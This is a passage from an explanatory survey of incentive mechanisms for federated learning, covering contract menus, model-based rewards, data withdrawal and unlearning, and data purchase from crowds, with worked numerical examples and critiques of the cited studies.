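In the simulation, the contracts reduce the server's total by up to 73.72% compared with a uniform contract that makes one offer to all five types. The index gives the same figure without a simulation. The uniform contract uses the deadline of type E, the slowest, and the cost of type C, the most expensive, so its sum is 8.5 + 7.1 = 15.6. The sum for type A is 4.1, which is 73.7% lower.

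This is a weak comparison, because the uniform contract costs more than buying from the worst type alone. It is designed for a hypothetical user who is as slow as E and as expensive as C. Compared with an offer that only A and B would accept, the saving is 38%. When the server knows the number of users of each type, the best contract is a single offer, so the saving comes entirely from choosing whom to recruit rather than from offering a menu.

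In the second test, Ding, Fang and Huang trained a neural network with 500 users on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and calculated the server's total as the measured loss plus the payments. The users took several training steps between uploads, although the theory allows only one. The contract reduced the server's total by up to 45.69% with 10 steps per round and up to 37.37% with 50.

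The contract therefore still helps when one of its assumptions fails, but less than the formula predicts. For the same two offers, the index implies a saving of at least 63% for any length of training. The advantage probably shrinks with more steps because each round then achieves more, so the extra rounds that fast users make possible are less valuable.

### Which data are really pooled

Pooling is most plausible when the server controls what each person works on. If a company gives crowd workers randomly chosen photographs to label, and they label equally well, one worker's labels can replace another's. Data that people already hold are less interchangeable.

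Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, divided standard datasets among 30 simulated users in different ways. When some users held far more CIFAR-10 photographs than others, federated averaging still reached 66% accuracy, the same as with equal shares. This is what we would expect if data are pooled, since only the total amount should then matter. But on two tabular datasets, uneven shares changed accuracy by four to six percentage points, lowering it on one and raising it on the other.

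Differences in what users hold did more damage. Jimenez and colleagues measured how much users' mixes of labels differed on a scale from 0, for identical mixes, to 1, for mixes with no label in common. The accuracy of federated averaging was:

| Difference in label mix | CIFAR-10 photographs | Clothing images | Forest-cover tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 90% | 85% |
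| 0.75 | 59% | 88% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 80% | 59% |

Pooling is a fair approximation for the two image datasets up to a difference of about 0.5, but at that difference accuracy on the forest-cover data has already fallen by ten points. These runs included every user. A server that buys from only one type gets no data from the others, so it could do worse.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli et al., 2026) compares published results on two collections of about 800,000 handwritten characters each. Median accuracy was 89% on the ordinary collection and 81% on the version that assigns each writer's characters to a separate user. Training on the second version also took 400 to 1,000 rounds to converge. The studies used different models, so the eight-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of natural differences between people's handwriting.

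Hospital data are a clearer case of data that aren't pooled. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) uses retinal images from hospitals in several regions. The images differ because the hospitals have different cameras, patients and clinical procedures. If a server bought data only from the cheapest hospital, it would learn a lot about that hospital's patients and camera but could miss what is different elsewhere.

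Ding, Fang and Huang's model is a doubtful fit even for Google's phone keyboard, the example they use to introduce it. They assume that all users' data come from the same distribution, but people write about different things in different ways. The contract also selects users with short communication times and low costs, who probably tend to have newer phones and better connections. If those people type differently from everyone else, the keyboard will suit them best.

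According to the survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (2021), the same researchers later allowed users' data to differ. The server may then choose more than one type, and its total is generally higher when it doesn't know each user's type.

A server can check which case it is in with a small paid pilot. The server trains one model on examples from the preferred type and another on the same number of examples from all types, then tests both on data from all users. If the two models do about equally well, buying from a single type is safe.

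## Pay contributors with a better model

A hospital that helps train a diagnostic model usually wants to use it, so the server may be able to reward the hospital with the model instead of money. Copies cost almost nothing to make. But the server has to attach conditions, because a user who would get the finished model anyway has little reason to contribute.

### Why a free model attracts free-riders

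Suppose all users hold the same kind of data, and a model trained on $D$ examples leaves each user with a loss of $A/D$. By the square-root rule, a user who trains alone at a marginal cost of $c$ per example does best with $\sqrt{A/c}$ examples. With $A = 10{,}000$, that user would train on 100 examples if each cost 1 cent and on 50 if each cost 4 cents.

In a federation, each user also benefits from the $M$ examples that the others supply. Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, show that the best amount then falls to

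$$m = \sqrt{\frac{A}{c}} - M$$

or to zero if that is negative. The cheaper user wants the total to reach 100 and will top it up to that level. The costlier user is satisfied with a total of 50 and so has no reason to supply anything. The two end up contributing 100 and 0. The cheaper user bears 200 cents, half in loss and half in costs, exactly as when training alone. The costlier user's burden drops from 400 cents to 100.

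Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove that this happens with any number of users and many kinds of accuracy curve. Only the user with the lowest cost contributes, and the federation collects no more data than that user would have collected alone. The waste grows with the number of users. If ten users with a cost of 4 cents per example join one with a cost of 1 cent, the total is still 100 examples and their combined burden is 1,200 cents. If the lowest-cost user collected 332 examples, the combined burden would be 663 cents.

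### Tie the model's quality to the contribution

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan's remedy is *accuracy shaping*, in which the server gives each user a model whose quality depends on how much that user contributed. Users send their data to the server, which knows everyone's marginal cost and publishes a schedule for each of them:

1. Up to the amount the user would have used alone, the user gets a model trained only on his or her own data.
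2. Beyond that, each extra example improves the user's model by slightly more than the example cost.
3. Once the user's model is as good as the joint model, the user simply gets the joint model, and further examples bring only the usual small improvement.

A user does best by contributing up to the point where the second stretch meets the third. If the reward in the second stretch barely exceeds the cost, this is the point where the user's total burden in the federation is the same as when training alone:

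$$\frac{A}{m + M} + c\,m = 2\sqrt{A c}$$

For the two users above, the solution is 160 and 90 examples:

| | Examples at 1 cent | Examples at 4 cents | Loss of each user | Burden of each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 100 | 50 | 100 and 200 | 200 and 400 |
| Joint model for everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 and 100 | 200 and 100 |
| Accuracy shaping | 160 | 90 | 40 and 40 | 200 and 400 |

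Karimireddy and colleagues prove that their scheme collects at least as much data as any other that rewards users only with models and leaves no user worse off than training alone. Users contribute enough data to receive the joint model, so the server never has to give anyone a weaker one.

The users gain nothing from working together, however, because all the benefit goes into extra data. This makes sense if outsiders benefit from the model. Karimireddy and colleagues imagine a government agency that makes self-driving car companies share their data, where better models could prevent accidents. It makes less sense if only the users benefit. In the table, the last example lowers the two users' combined loss by about a third of a cent but costs at least a cent to supply.

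Accuracy shaping can also get a group to solve a problem that none of its members would attempt alone. Suppose a perfect model is worth 1 to each user, a model trained on $D$ examples is worth $0.95 - 2/\sqrt{D}$, and each example costs 0.1. A lone user loses money at any data size. If everyone gets the joint model whether or not they contribute, still nobody contributes. With accuracy shaping, four users can supply five examples each, which costs each of them 0.5 and gives them a model worth just over 0.5. Three users would be too few. It is also a stable outcome for nobody to contribute, since there is then no joint model to earn. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore suggest that the server commit some data of its own.

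The results assume that the server knows or can verify costs. If it relied on users' reports, the 1-cent user in the table could claim a cost of 4 cents. The server would expect about 85 examples from each user, and that user's burden would be 144 cents instead of 200. Karimireddy and colleagues analyze the case in which each user's cost is either low or high and only the user knows which. The server then has to give high-cost users a model that is worse than the joint one, or low-cost users would claim high costs to get the joint model for less data.

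### Fines and a contest

Bornstein and colleagues give everyone the joint model and use money to discourage free-riding. In their scheme, Federated Agent Cost Truthfulness (FACT), each user reports a marginal cost, from which the server calculates how much data that user would have used alone. The server then charges a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the user's contribution and a target. It sets the target slightly above the solo amount, so that at the solo amount, the penalty saved by adding one more example just offsets that example's net cost to the user.

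The two users therefore go back to supplying 100 and 50 examples. Their total of 150 is more than the 100 they supply when the joint model is free, but far less than the 250 under accuracy shaping. The model's loss is 67 cents, so the users gain 33 and 133 cents from joining, before the penalty. The server can set the penalty at any share of that gain. At one half, it charges them 17 and 67 cents even though both acted as intended.

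With the penalty alone, users can profit by overstating their costs. Suppose that other users supply 900 examples and the penalty is a tenth of the gain from joining. A user with a cost of 1 can report two different costs:

| Reported cost | Examples | Loss | True cost | Penalty | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 9 | 119 |
| 4 | 50 | 10.5 | 50 | 19 | 79.5 |

The lie raises the penalty, because the server now estimates a larger gain to the user from joining, but the user saves much more in data costs than the increase in the penalty.

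To stop this, FACT adds a fee and a contest. The fee requires each user to pay the server the rest of the gain from joining. Whatever cost the user reports, the penalty and fee together leave a burden of $A/m + c\,m$, where $c$ is the user's true cost. This is the same burden as training alone, so the user has no reason to supply less than the solo amount.

After training, the server puts users into random groups of three. In each group, the user whose reported cost lies between the other two wins a prize of about three times the average fee. The reported cost now affects only the chance of winning, which is

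$$2F(1 - F)$$

where $F$ is the share of users whose costs are below the reported one. The chance is highest, at one half, for the median cost. Bornstein and colleagues assume that users know nothing about other people's costs, so each believes that anyone else's cost is equally likely to be higher or lower. A user who believes this expects to be at the median and does best by being honest.

FACT is truthful only among users who don't know how their costs compare with others', which is a strong assumption. A hospital with modern record systems probably knows that its costs are lower than most. If they are lower than 90% of the others, it wins 18% of the time by reporting honestly and half the time by reporting the median cost.

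The experiments do not test this assumption, because Bornstein and colleagues drew the costs of each user's rivals from a bell curve centred on that user's own cost. This put every user at the median, where honest reporting is the best strategy, and users did do best when they reported their true costs. The experiments trained image classifiers with 16 users on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, and with 10 simulated hospitals on photographs of skin lesions. Users who joined FACT had a lower average burden than users who trained alone, by a factor of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on MNIST, and by about 66% in the hospital case.

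The averages also hide uneven outcomes. Two-thirds of the users in the contest lose, and they end up no better off than if they had trained alone.

### A menu of models

*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct counterpart to the money menu. Each option pairs a data contribution with a model of a certain quality. The server knows the number of users and the probability of each cost type, but not each user's type. It designs the menu to make the joint model as accurate as possible. Users want a good model in return for little data, and can always train one alone. Training alone is worth more to low-cost users because they can collect more data.

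Suppose a perfect model is worth 100 to every user, and each example costs a type 1 user 0.01 and a type 2 user 0.02. Training alone, a type 1 user would use about 1,150 examples and get a model worth 76, for a gain of 64 after costs. A type 2 user would use about 720 examples and get a model worth 70, for a gain of 55.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the server knows the users' costs, it should give everyone the joint model and ask each user for the most data they will supply without being worse off than they would be alone. Accuracy shaping produces this same outcome. With one user of each type, their formulas give contributions of about 2,190 and 1,540 examples and a joint model worth 86.

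With private costs, type 1 would rather supply 1,540 examples than 2,190 for the same model. Even if the server knows that there is one user of each type, it can collect at most about 2,900 examples from the two users instead of 3,730. It can do this by asking each user for 1,450 examples and giving both the joint model, which is now worth 84. Type 2 gains 55, the same as alone. Type 1 gains 70, and the 6 it gains over working alone is its information rent.

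With more types, the payment formula from the money menu still applies, with the expected value of each type's model in place of the payment. Every type's reward also includes what the costliest type would gain by training alone. The server must check that the cheaper types gain at least as much as they would by training alone. The cheapest type always gets the joint model.

Unlike a cash payment, which the server can increase, a model reward can be no better than the best model the server has. When the server publishes the menu of contracts, it doesn't yet know how good that model will be, because that depends on which types of contributor take part.

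Wang and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first require only that the promised values stay within the limit on average, which makes the problem convex. Every local optimum is then a global one, and standard software can solve the problem. After training, the server gives each type a model worth a fixed fraction of the joint model's actual value, so it never owes more than it has. For example, if the server expected a joint model worth 80 and promised a type 60, that type gets a model worth three quarters of the joint model's actual value.

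In the numerical results for two types, offering both types a single option was more likely to be best when the costly type was common. Users hiding their costs harmed the joint model most when there were few users and the two types were about equally common.

Wang and colleagues also simulated ten users drawn from five equally likely types. In one case, costs were so high that no type would have trained a model alone, but with a menu all of them contributed and received a usable model. In another, the costliest type's examples cost 500 times as much as the cheapest type's. A user of the costliest type supplied about 104 examples and got a model worth 52.2. They present this as evidence that small players can still gain, but the examples cost 0.5 each, or 52.2 in total, so the user only breaks even.

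The server never has a reason to leave anyone out, whereas with the money menu it may drop the costliest types to save on rents. It can always add an option that asks for the amount of data a user would use alone and returns a model as good as the one that user would train alone. Nobody else would prefer this to their own option, and the server gets extra data at no expense.

Wang and colleagues also argue that without a contract, private costs lead either to no contributions or to no stable outcome. This follows from their unusually strict definition of stability, which requires a contribution to be best both for all users of a type acting together and for one user acting alone. Under the usual definition, which considers one user at a time, any user who would train a model alone has a reason to contribute if nobody else does.

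### When it matters whose data they are

Procaccia and colleagues drop the assumption, used so far, that one user's examples are as good as another's. They trained classifiers on a fixed number of handwritten characters from two writers, and the classifiers read the first writer's handwriting better as that writer's share of the data grew. A similar test with the speeches of Hamlet and Iago also showed that a user's own data help that user most.

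In their model, each user wants the joint model to reach a certain accuracy on their own data, with a certain probability, while contributing as little data as possible. Suppose Alice's data are 90% cats and 10% dogs, Bob's are the reverse, and each needs a model trained on both animals. If each contributes one example, the chance of getting both animals is 82%. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 16 examples for a similar chance. Both outcomes are stable, because neither user can do better by changing their contribution alone, but the second takes eight times as much data.

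There may also be no stable outcome. Procaccia and colleagues construct a case with three users, in which user 1 can rely on user 2's data, user 2 on user 3's, and user 3 on user 1's. If user 1 contributes, user 3 stops. User 2 then has nobody to rely on and starts contributing, which lets user 1 stop, so user 3 has to start again, and so on. A stable outcome exists only if users may choose at random whether to contribute.

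A central planner could avoid all this by telling everyone how much to supply, but finding the plan that needs the fewest examples is hard. Training rules out any candidate model that gets an example wrong. The planner needs a small set of examples that rules out every bad candidate, which is a version of the set cover problem. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given number of examples is enough is NP-hard, even with a single user, so no known method is fast in all cases.

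They therefore settle for an approximation. For two candidate models, let $p_i$ be the share of user $i$'s data on which they disagree. The chance that a pooled sample contains no example that tells them apart is

$$\prod_i (1 - p_i)^{m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from user $i$. The planner needs this chance to be small for every pair that a user must be able to tell apart. Taking logarithms turns each requirement into a weighted sum of the $m_i$, so a computer can quickly find the cheapest plan that satisfies them all. The result costs more than the true optimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In a test on the handwritten characters, the plan used 1.67 times as many examples as necessary with 5 candidates and 4.2 times as many with 50.

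The planner still has to learn what each user's data look like, and users could lie about that to get a smaller quota. Procaccia and colleagues propose paying each user exactly the cost of their examples. Users then care only about whether the model works on their data, not how many examples they supply, so they have no reason to lie.

This rule requires the planner to know the marginal costs, while Wang and colleagues allow costs to be private but assume that all data are alike. Neither design handles contributors who have private information about both their costs and their data.

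The reimbursement rule also needs money from outside the federation. For two users, Procaccia and colleagues prove that, within broad limits, no other payment rule based on contributions keeps users honest when the plan is only approximate. The planner can recover some of the money by charging a fixed joining fee that doesn't depend on what a user reports. Users should be willing to pay up to what they would have spent on data when training alone.

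### Money or models

Users can also pay one another, so the server needs no budget. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two ways to do this when every user can choose to train alone.

One payment scheme is based on the Shapley value, the amount a user's data add to the group's total benefit, averaged over all the orders in which users could join. Each user's benefit, including payments, equals his or her Shapley value. The scheme seems fair, but it leads some users to contribute too much because it credits them with what their data would add to small groups, where data are scarce and so worth more.

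Under the other method, the externality mechanism, users propose contributions and prices, and the server combines the proposals so that nobody can influence the prices they face. In the stable outcome, each user gets back the cost of contributing and pays a charge based on the benefit received from the data, and the total contribution is the best one for the group. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that under mild conditions no user would be better off alone, even when users' data differ, as long as nobody's data harm anyone else's model. Shapley payments don't guarantee this, because a user whose data help others can still do better by leaving. The externality mechanism requires that at least three users benefit from each user's data.

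The schemes lead to very different amounts of data. Here are the results for three identical users with a cost of 1 cent per example and $A = 10{,}000$:

| Scheme | Examples per user | Loss of each user | Average burden per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Joint model for everyone | 33 | 100 | 133 |
| Externality mechanism | 58 | 58 | 115 |
| FACT | 100 | 33 | 156 to 200 |
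| Accuracy shaping | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The burden under FACT depends on how much of the money the server returns as prizes. Accuracy shaping produces by far the best model, and the externality mechanism is best for the users. A federation of companies that only want to cut their own costs should prefer the externality mechanism, while a public health agency might accept accuracy shaping.

Paying contributors with model access can save a server money it would otherwise spend on data, because access is "replicable and costless to distribute" (*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, 2025). But access is worthless to people who have no use for the model, so they need to be paid in money. A crowd worker who labels street signs doesn't need a street-sign classifier, and a phone owner may barely notice a slightly better keyboard.

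Paying with models can also destroy value. When users' costs are private, the server may give a high-cost user a worse model than it could, even though a better copy would be free. A rent paid in money at least goes to someone. The server can weaken a model by training it on only part of the pooled data, or by likelihood tempering, which makes the model learn less from each example. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) uses both methods to reward users who join early with better models than late joiners get.

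Weakening a model works only if users don't already have the good one. In ordinary federated learning, participants receive the joint model in every round and could keep the last copy. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this problem because their users send data to the server and get a model back at the end. A server that trains on users' devices would have to send weaker models during training as well, or rely on a contract that forbids keeping copies. It would also need to stop users from sharing the joint model with one another.

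Any reward based on the number of examples also tempts users to pad their data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) gives the example of users who submit duplicates. A server has to detect these duplicates whether it rewards users with money or with models.

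## Keep users who can leave after training

A user who has accepted an option can still ask the server, after training, to remove their data from the model. The server then has to repair the model, and it may have paid for examples it can no longer use. It can limit the damage by planning for withdrawals when it writes the menu and by paying some users to stay.

### What a withdrawal involves

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data. According to *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026), the European right extends to data that have already helped to train a shared model. Deleting the files isn't enough, because the data still influence the model. The server could retrain from scratch without the leaver, but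 that is slow, so researchers have developed faster methods, called *federated unlearning*, that produce nearly the same model. Some of these methods, described in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), store users' past updates and later correct them to remove the leaver's influence. In the version that Ding and colleagues use, the remaining users continue training the finished model on their own data until it settles on the best model for them. The number of extra rounds grows with the sum of the leavers' squared training losses, so removing even a few people with very unusual data can take many rounds.

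When a user leaves, the work of making the model forget them falls on the users who stay. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that without fair incentives for this work, a system that lets people leave and proves it has forgotten them probably won't last.

### A game in four stages

Ding and colleagues build withdrawal into the contract as a game with four stages:

1. The server publishes a menu of data sizes and payments.
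2. Users choose their options and train the model.
3. Each user finds out how badly the model fits his or her data and decides whether to withdraw them. Anyone who withdraws must return the whole payment.
4. The server offers some of these users extra money to stay. The others leave, and everyone who remains helps with the unlearning.

Users who leave must return their payment, because otherwise they would profit from leaving. Each type 3 user in the running example supplies 35 examples for 140 cents, at a cost of 4 cents per example. Suppose half of this cost is training effort and half is the privacy loss the user expects. A user who stays breaks even, but one who trains, keeps the money and then withdraws spends only 70 cents on training and avoids the privacy loss, for a profit of 70 cents. Every user would do this, and the server would have paid for a model it had to unlearn completely.

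If users who leave must return the payment, they lose the 70 cents of effort they put in, so a privacy loss slightly higher than they expected won't make them leave. Suppose the loss is 3 cents per example instead of 2. Staying leaves the user 35 cents worse off than not joining, but leaving would leave them 70 cents worse off, so they stay. At 5 cents per example, staying would leave them 105 cents worse off, so they withdraw.

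The rule could cause legal trouble in Europe, where, under the GDPR's recitals, people should be able to withdraw consent without detriment. Having to repay money for data that the server can no longer use is arguably no detriment, but it also leaves the user unpaid for their work.

### How the chance of leaving enters the cost

Users know when they sign that they may leave later. Let $p$ be the chance that a user of a given type asks to withdraw, and $R$ the number of unlearning rounds the user expects. The marginal cost becomes

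$$c = \xi\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \frac{\theta T}{1-p} + \theta R$$

A user who leaves after training with probability $p$ always bears the training effort but gets paid only with probability $1-p$, so the payment has to make up for effort that may go unpaid. If $p$ is 10%, training effort of 2 cents per example counts as 2.22 cents. The privacy cost doesn't change, because a user who leaves neither suffers the privacy loss nor gets paid for it. The server ranks users by the adjusted cost and uses the same square-root contract as before.

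In Ding and colleagues' simulation, which has five types of 1,000 users each and 100 training rounds, about 14 users ask to leave and the server retains about half of them. The formula then gives an $R$ of about eight rounds, which is probably too low because it uses the average user's loss, and the users who leave in the simulation have the highest losses. If the seven who go have losses near the maximum of 1, $R$ is closer to 25. A designer should therefore estimate $R$ from the users who are likely to leave.

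### Whom the server pays to stay

By the fourth stage, the server knows enough about each user to offer exactly the amount that makes staying as good as leaving. The user whose privacy loss is 5 cents per example needs 35 cents, plus the cost of the unlearning work, and loses 70 cents in total whether they stay or leave. Users therefore can't profit by pretending to want to leave.

The server gains most from keeping users who contribute a lot and need little compensation. It also has a reason to keep some users with high losses. They suffer more from the privacy risk and so need larger offers, but if they leave, unlearning takes more rounds, and the server must pay every user it retains for those rounds. In the simulation, the server mostly kept the largest contributors, who didn't necessarily have the lowest losses.

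Finding the best group means comparing every possible combination of leavers. With 14 leavers there are 16,384 combinations, which a computer can check easily, but with 40 there are about a trillion. When there are many leavers, Ding and colleagues suggest first sorting them into a few categories.

Unlearning also creates work for the thousands of users who never asked to leave. Their payments are already fixed when the server decides whom to keep, so it has no reason to spare them that work. It may let someone leave even if the users as a whole would have paid that person to stay.

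Tailored offers also require the server to know how sensitive each leaver is about privacy. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) proposes a retention scheme without this requirement, in which the server raises a single price and users decide when to accept. If three leavers need 20, 35 and 50 cents to stay, keeping two of them costs the server 55 cents with tailored offers and 70 cents at a single price of 35 cents each. The single price gives the first user a profit of 15 cents, so users can profit by asking to leave without meaning it.

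### What planning ahead saves

Ding and colleagues' design lowers the server's cost but leaves users worse off. It plans the menu and the response to withdrawals together, which cuts the server's cost by up to 53.91% compared with a server that ignores withdrawals until they happen. Compared with a server that makes no retention offers, the saving is up to 11.59% and grows with the number of users.

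These percentages depend heavily on invented inputs, because Ding and colleagues drew users' losses and contributions at random instead of training a model. The contributions average 0.00005 but have a spread of 0.04, hundreds of times as large, so a few simulated users are extremely valuable. Only about 14 users ask to leave, so the saving from retention offers probably comes from a handful of them. Ding and colleagues report similar results with other settings and plan to use real datasets in later work.

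### Why users can gain when their costs are higher

The server could instead forbid withdrawals, if the law allows it, but users would then worry more about privacy. The next table applies the payment formula to the simulation's inputs for both cases. Gains are in thousands of payment units.

| Training effort | Marginal cost if users can leave | Marginal cost if they can't | Gain if they can leave | Gain if they can't |
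|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 508 | 3,300 | 329 | 609 |
| 4 | 1,283 | 7,200 | 145 | 178 |
| 6 | 1,350 | 6,200 | 129 | 277 |
| 9 | 2,075 | 9,700 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,683 | 5,800 | 65 | 323 |

Four of the five groups gain more when they can't leave, although their costs are three to seven times as high. The gaps between the groups' costs are wider, so information rents are larger. The server pays these rents, and its total cost more than doubles. The group with a training effort of 10 gains proportionally the most from a ban on leaving. It has the second-lowest cost when nobody can leave, but the second-highest when everyone can.

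When unlearning becomes more costly, the preferences reverse, and users tend to prefer the contract that allows withdrawal while the server prefers a ban. This happens because each unlearning round costs users in proportion to their training effort, so extra rounds widen the gaps between types under that contract. A regulator shouldn't conclude that people are better off without a right to erasure, because the model assumes that the server always pays users enough to cover what they fear losing.

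### When one withdrawal leads to another

Each departure adds unlearning work for everyone who stays, so withdrawals can spread. Suppose four users would gain −5, 8, 15 and 60 cents by staying rather than leaving, and each departure costs every remaining user 10 cents. The first user leaves, which turns the second user's gain of 8 cents into a loss of 2. Once both have left, the third user would lose 5 cents by staying, so only the fourth remains. If users expect the server to retain half of the users who ask to leave, each request adds only 5 cents to the expected cost of staying. The second user still gains 3 cents and stays, so only the first asks to leave. Expecting retention offers can therefore keep users from leaving even before the server makes any.

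*Strategic Data Revocation in Federated Unlearning* (Ding, Wei and Berry, 2023) studies users who want the model for themselves and may withdraw only part of their data. When unlearning is costly, one user's withdrawal may lead others to withdraw too. When it costs almost nothing, users keep more data in the model as others withdraw, because each example is then worth more.

Partial withdrawal can leave more or less data in the model than an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose that a model trained on $D$ examples is worth $\ln D$ to a user, each of the user's own examples in the model carries a privacy cost of 0.01, and other people supply 60 examples. The user would ideally leave 40 in the model. With an all-or-nothing choice, a user who holds 100 examples would withdraw them all, so partial withdrawal leaves 40 more in the model. A user who holds 50 would leave them all, so partial withdrawal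 leaves 10 fewer.

The users who stay may also get a worse model, especially if their data resemble the data of those who left. In *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore pay the remaining users to take part in unlearning, and set each user's price by how much data they have and how unusual it is. In one news-sorting test, retraining without the users who left lowered the accuracy of the worst-affected remaining user by 11 percentage points. The drop was 1 point with tailored payments and 2 with a uniform price, so most of the benefit came from paying people at all. Tailoring mattered more for images when users' data differed most, raising accuracy across all the original users by 6 points over retraining, compared with 1 point for the uniform price. Unlearning the news model took 97 minutes, and retraining it took 157.

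### Renegotiate halfway through

Users may also fail to deliver without withdrawing anything, for example because a battery runs down or a hospital needs its computers for something else, and the server may have misjudged the mix of user types. *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (Tan, Tang and Yu, 2025) lets the server revise the contract during training. The server starts by treating ten types as equally likely. After 25 of 50 rounds, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each user belongs to each type, based on what the user has done so far. If the model is still improving and enough money is left, the server proposes a new contract, and users who refuse it keep the old one.

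The experiments tested this with 45 simulated data owners on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows how much more the server gained than with a contract that stayed fixed.

| Dataset | Similar data for every owner | Different data for each owner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| EMNIST | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.3% | 11.6% |

Renegotiation helped a lot only on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three datasets. Tan and colleagues' headline figure of 45.76% is the average improvement over four rival methods on CIFAR-10 when each owner has different data. Three of those methods don't use contracts.

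The right to refuse protects users from worse terms, but they may still have a reason to lie about their type to get a better follow-up offer. In the running example, a type 1 user who expected a second offer did better by posing as type 3. Tan and colleagues check that users have no reason to lie when each contract is considered by itself, but not whether users could gain by behaving differently in the first half to get a better contract in the second.

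### Pay more for the early rounds

A server can also vary payment over time because some rounds matter more than others. In neural networks, poor data or low participation early in training can do damage that later effort doesn't repair, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a joining time to each option in their *Carpe Diem* contract. Users receive a salary plus a bonus that depends on their effort and on a multiplier. In critical rounds the multiplier is

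$$h(t) = 1 + \frac{\vartheta}{\ln(2t)}$$

where $t$ is the round and $\vartheta$ sets the size of the bonus. Afterwards it is 1. With $\vartheta = 1$, the multiplier is 2.44 in the first round, 1.72 in the second and 1.33 in the tenth. Because effort gets harder the more of it a user puts in, the user's best effort is proportional to the multiplier, and the bonus is proportional to its square. The first-round bonus is therefore about six times as large as one after the critical rounds. The server treats training as critical while a measure based on the size of users' updates keeps rising by at least 1% per round.

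In a simulation with 15 users and 25 rounds, the first ten of them critical, the server gained up to 7.2% more than with a contract that ignored timing and up to 23.1% more than with a fixed price per unit of effort. The simulation assumes that early effort is worth more, by the same multiplier that sets the bonus, so it can't test whether timing matters. A more informative test used real training with ten users who held different amounts and kinds of data. The model reached its target accuracy in about 20 rounds, compared with about 61 for ordinary contracts, and its final accuracy was up to 9% higher. This is good evidence that having the best data early helps, but the researchers assumed that users would respond to the bonuses as the theory predicts.

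Early bonuses may make it harder to handle users who withdraw. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, point out that contributions from critical periods have unusually persistent effects on a model, so the data the server pays most for may also be the hardest to unlearn. They propose retraining with a few users whose data are informative but have little connection with the departing user's data.

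### Make the model worth staying for

Organisations that take part to get the joint model will stop if it works worse for them than their own. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) encourages them to stay without paying them, by changing how much each user's update counts in the average. Each user tests the joint model on its own data and estimates how accuracy would change with its weight. It sends the server this estimate as a simple curve, along with the minimum accuracy it will accept. The server then looks for weights that satisfy as many users as possible.

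It builds in a safety margin by preparing several sets of weights and requiring that a user's average accuracy across them reach the minimum. It then uses the average of those sets. Because the curves bend downwards, the user's accuracy at the average weights is at least as high as their average accuracy across the sets.

The researchers trained image classifiers for users who took part only when the joint model beat their own. On the more unevenly divided version of CIFAR-10, their method kept 53% of users and reached 67% accuracy, compared with 11% of users and 17% accuracy under ordinary federated averaging. Much of this gap arose because ordinary averaging starts badly and users leave. Its accuracy rose to 48% when the researchers forced everyone to take part for the first five rounds. With only one set of weights, their method reached 64% accuracy with 29% of users taking part, so the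 safety margin raised participation more than accuracy.

The method relies on honest reports, so a user could get more weight by demanding a higher minimum than it needs. It also keeps using the last update from any user who stops taking part. This helps when the user may return, but the server can't do it if the user has asked it to forget their data.

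## Buy data from a crowd on a fixed budget

So far each user has held many examples, and the server has chosen how many to buy. In a survey or a crowd-sourced dataset, a person often has only one data point to sell, such as a body weight or a diagnosis, so the server can't ask an expensive user for a smaller amount. Instead, it can buy from expensive users less often and give their answers more weight. The square-root rule then still applies, with the probability of buying in place of the data size.

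### Why a flat price gives the wrong answer

Chen and Zheng (2018), in *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation*, give the example of a survey about exercise. People who work out regularly may wear a fitness tracker that records everything, so they find it easy to report. Suppose a server approaches 300 people, drawn at random from a large population, to learn what share of the population exercises regularly:

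| | People approached | Cost of reporting | Share who exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 100 | 1 cent | 90% |
| Type 2 | 100 | 2 cents | 50% |
| Type 3 | 100 | 4 cents | 10% |

The true share of people who exercise is 50%. If the server offers everyone 2 cents, types 1 and 2 accept, and 70% of them say they exercise. Approaching more people would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 70%.

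Everyone would accept 4 cents, but paying everyone would cost 1,200 cents. With a budget of 556 cents, the server can offer 4 cents to 139 people chosen at random. The estimate is then right on average, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, but the server pays type 1 users four times their cost.

In practice, people's costs of sharing data seem to be linked to the data itself. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) describe an earlier experiment in which people named a price for revealing their weight and age, and the price varied with their personal attributes. A server that bought only from the people who named the lowest prices would probably misjudge the average weight.

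### Buy at random, then reweight

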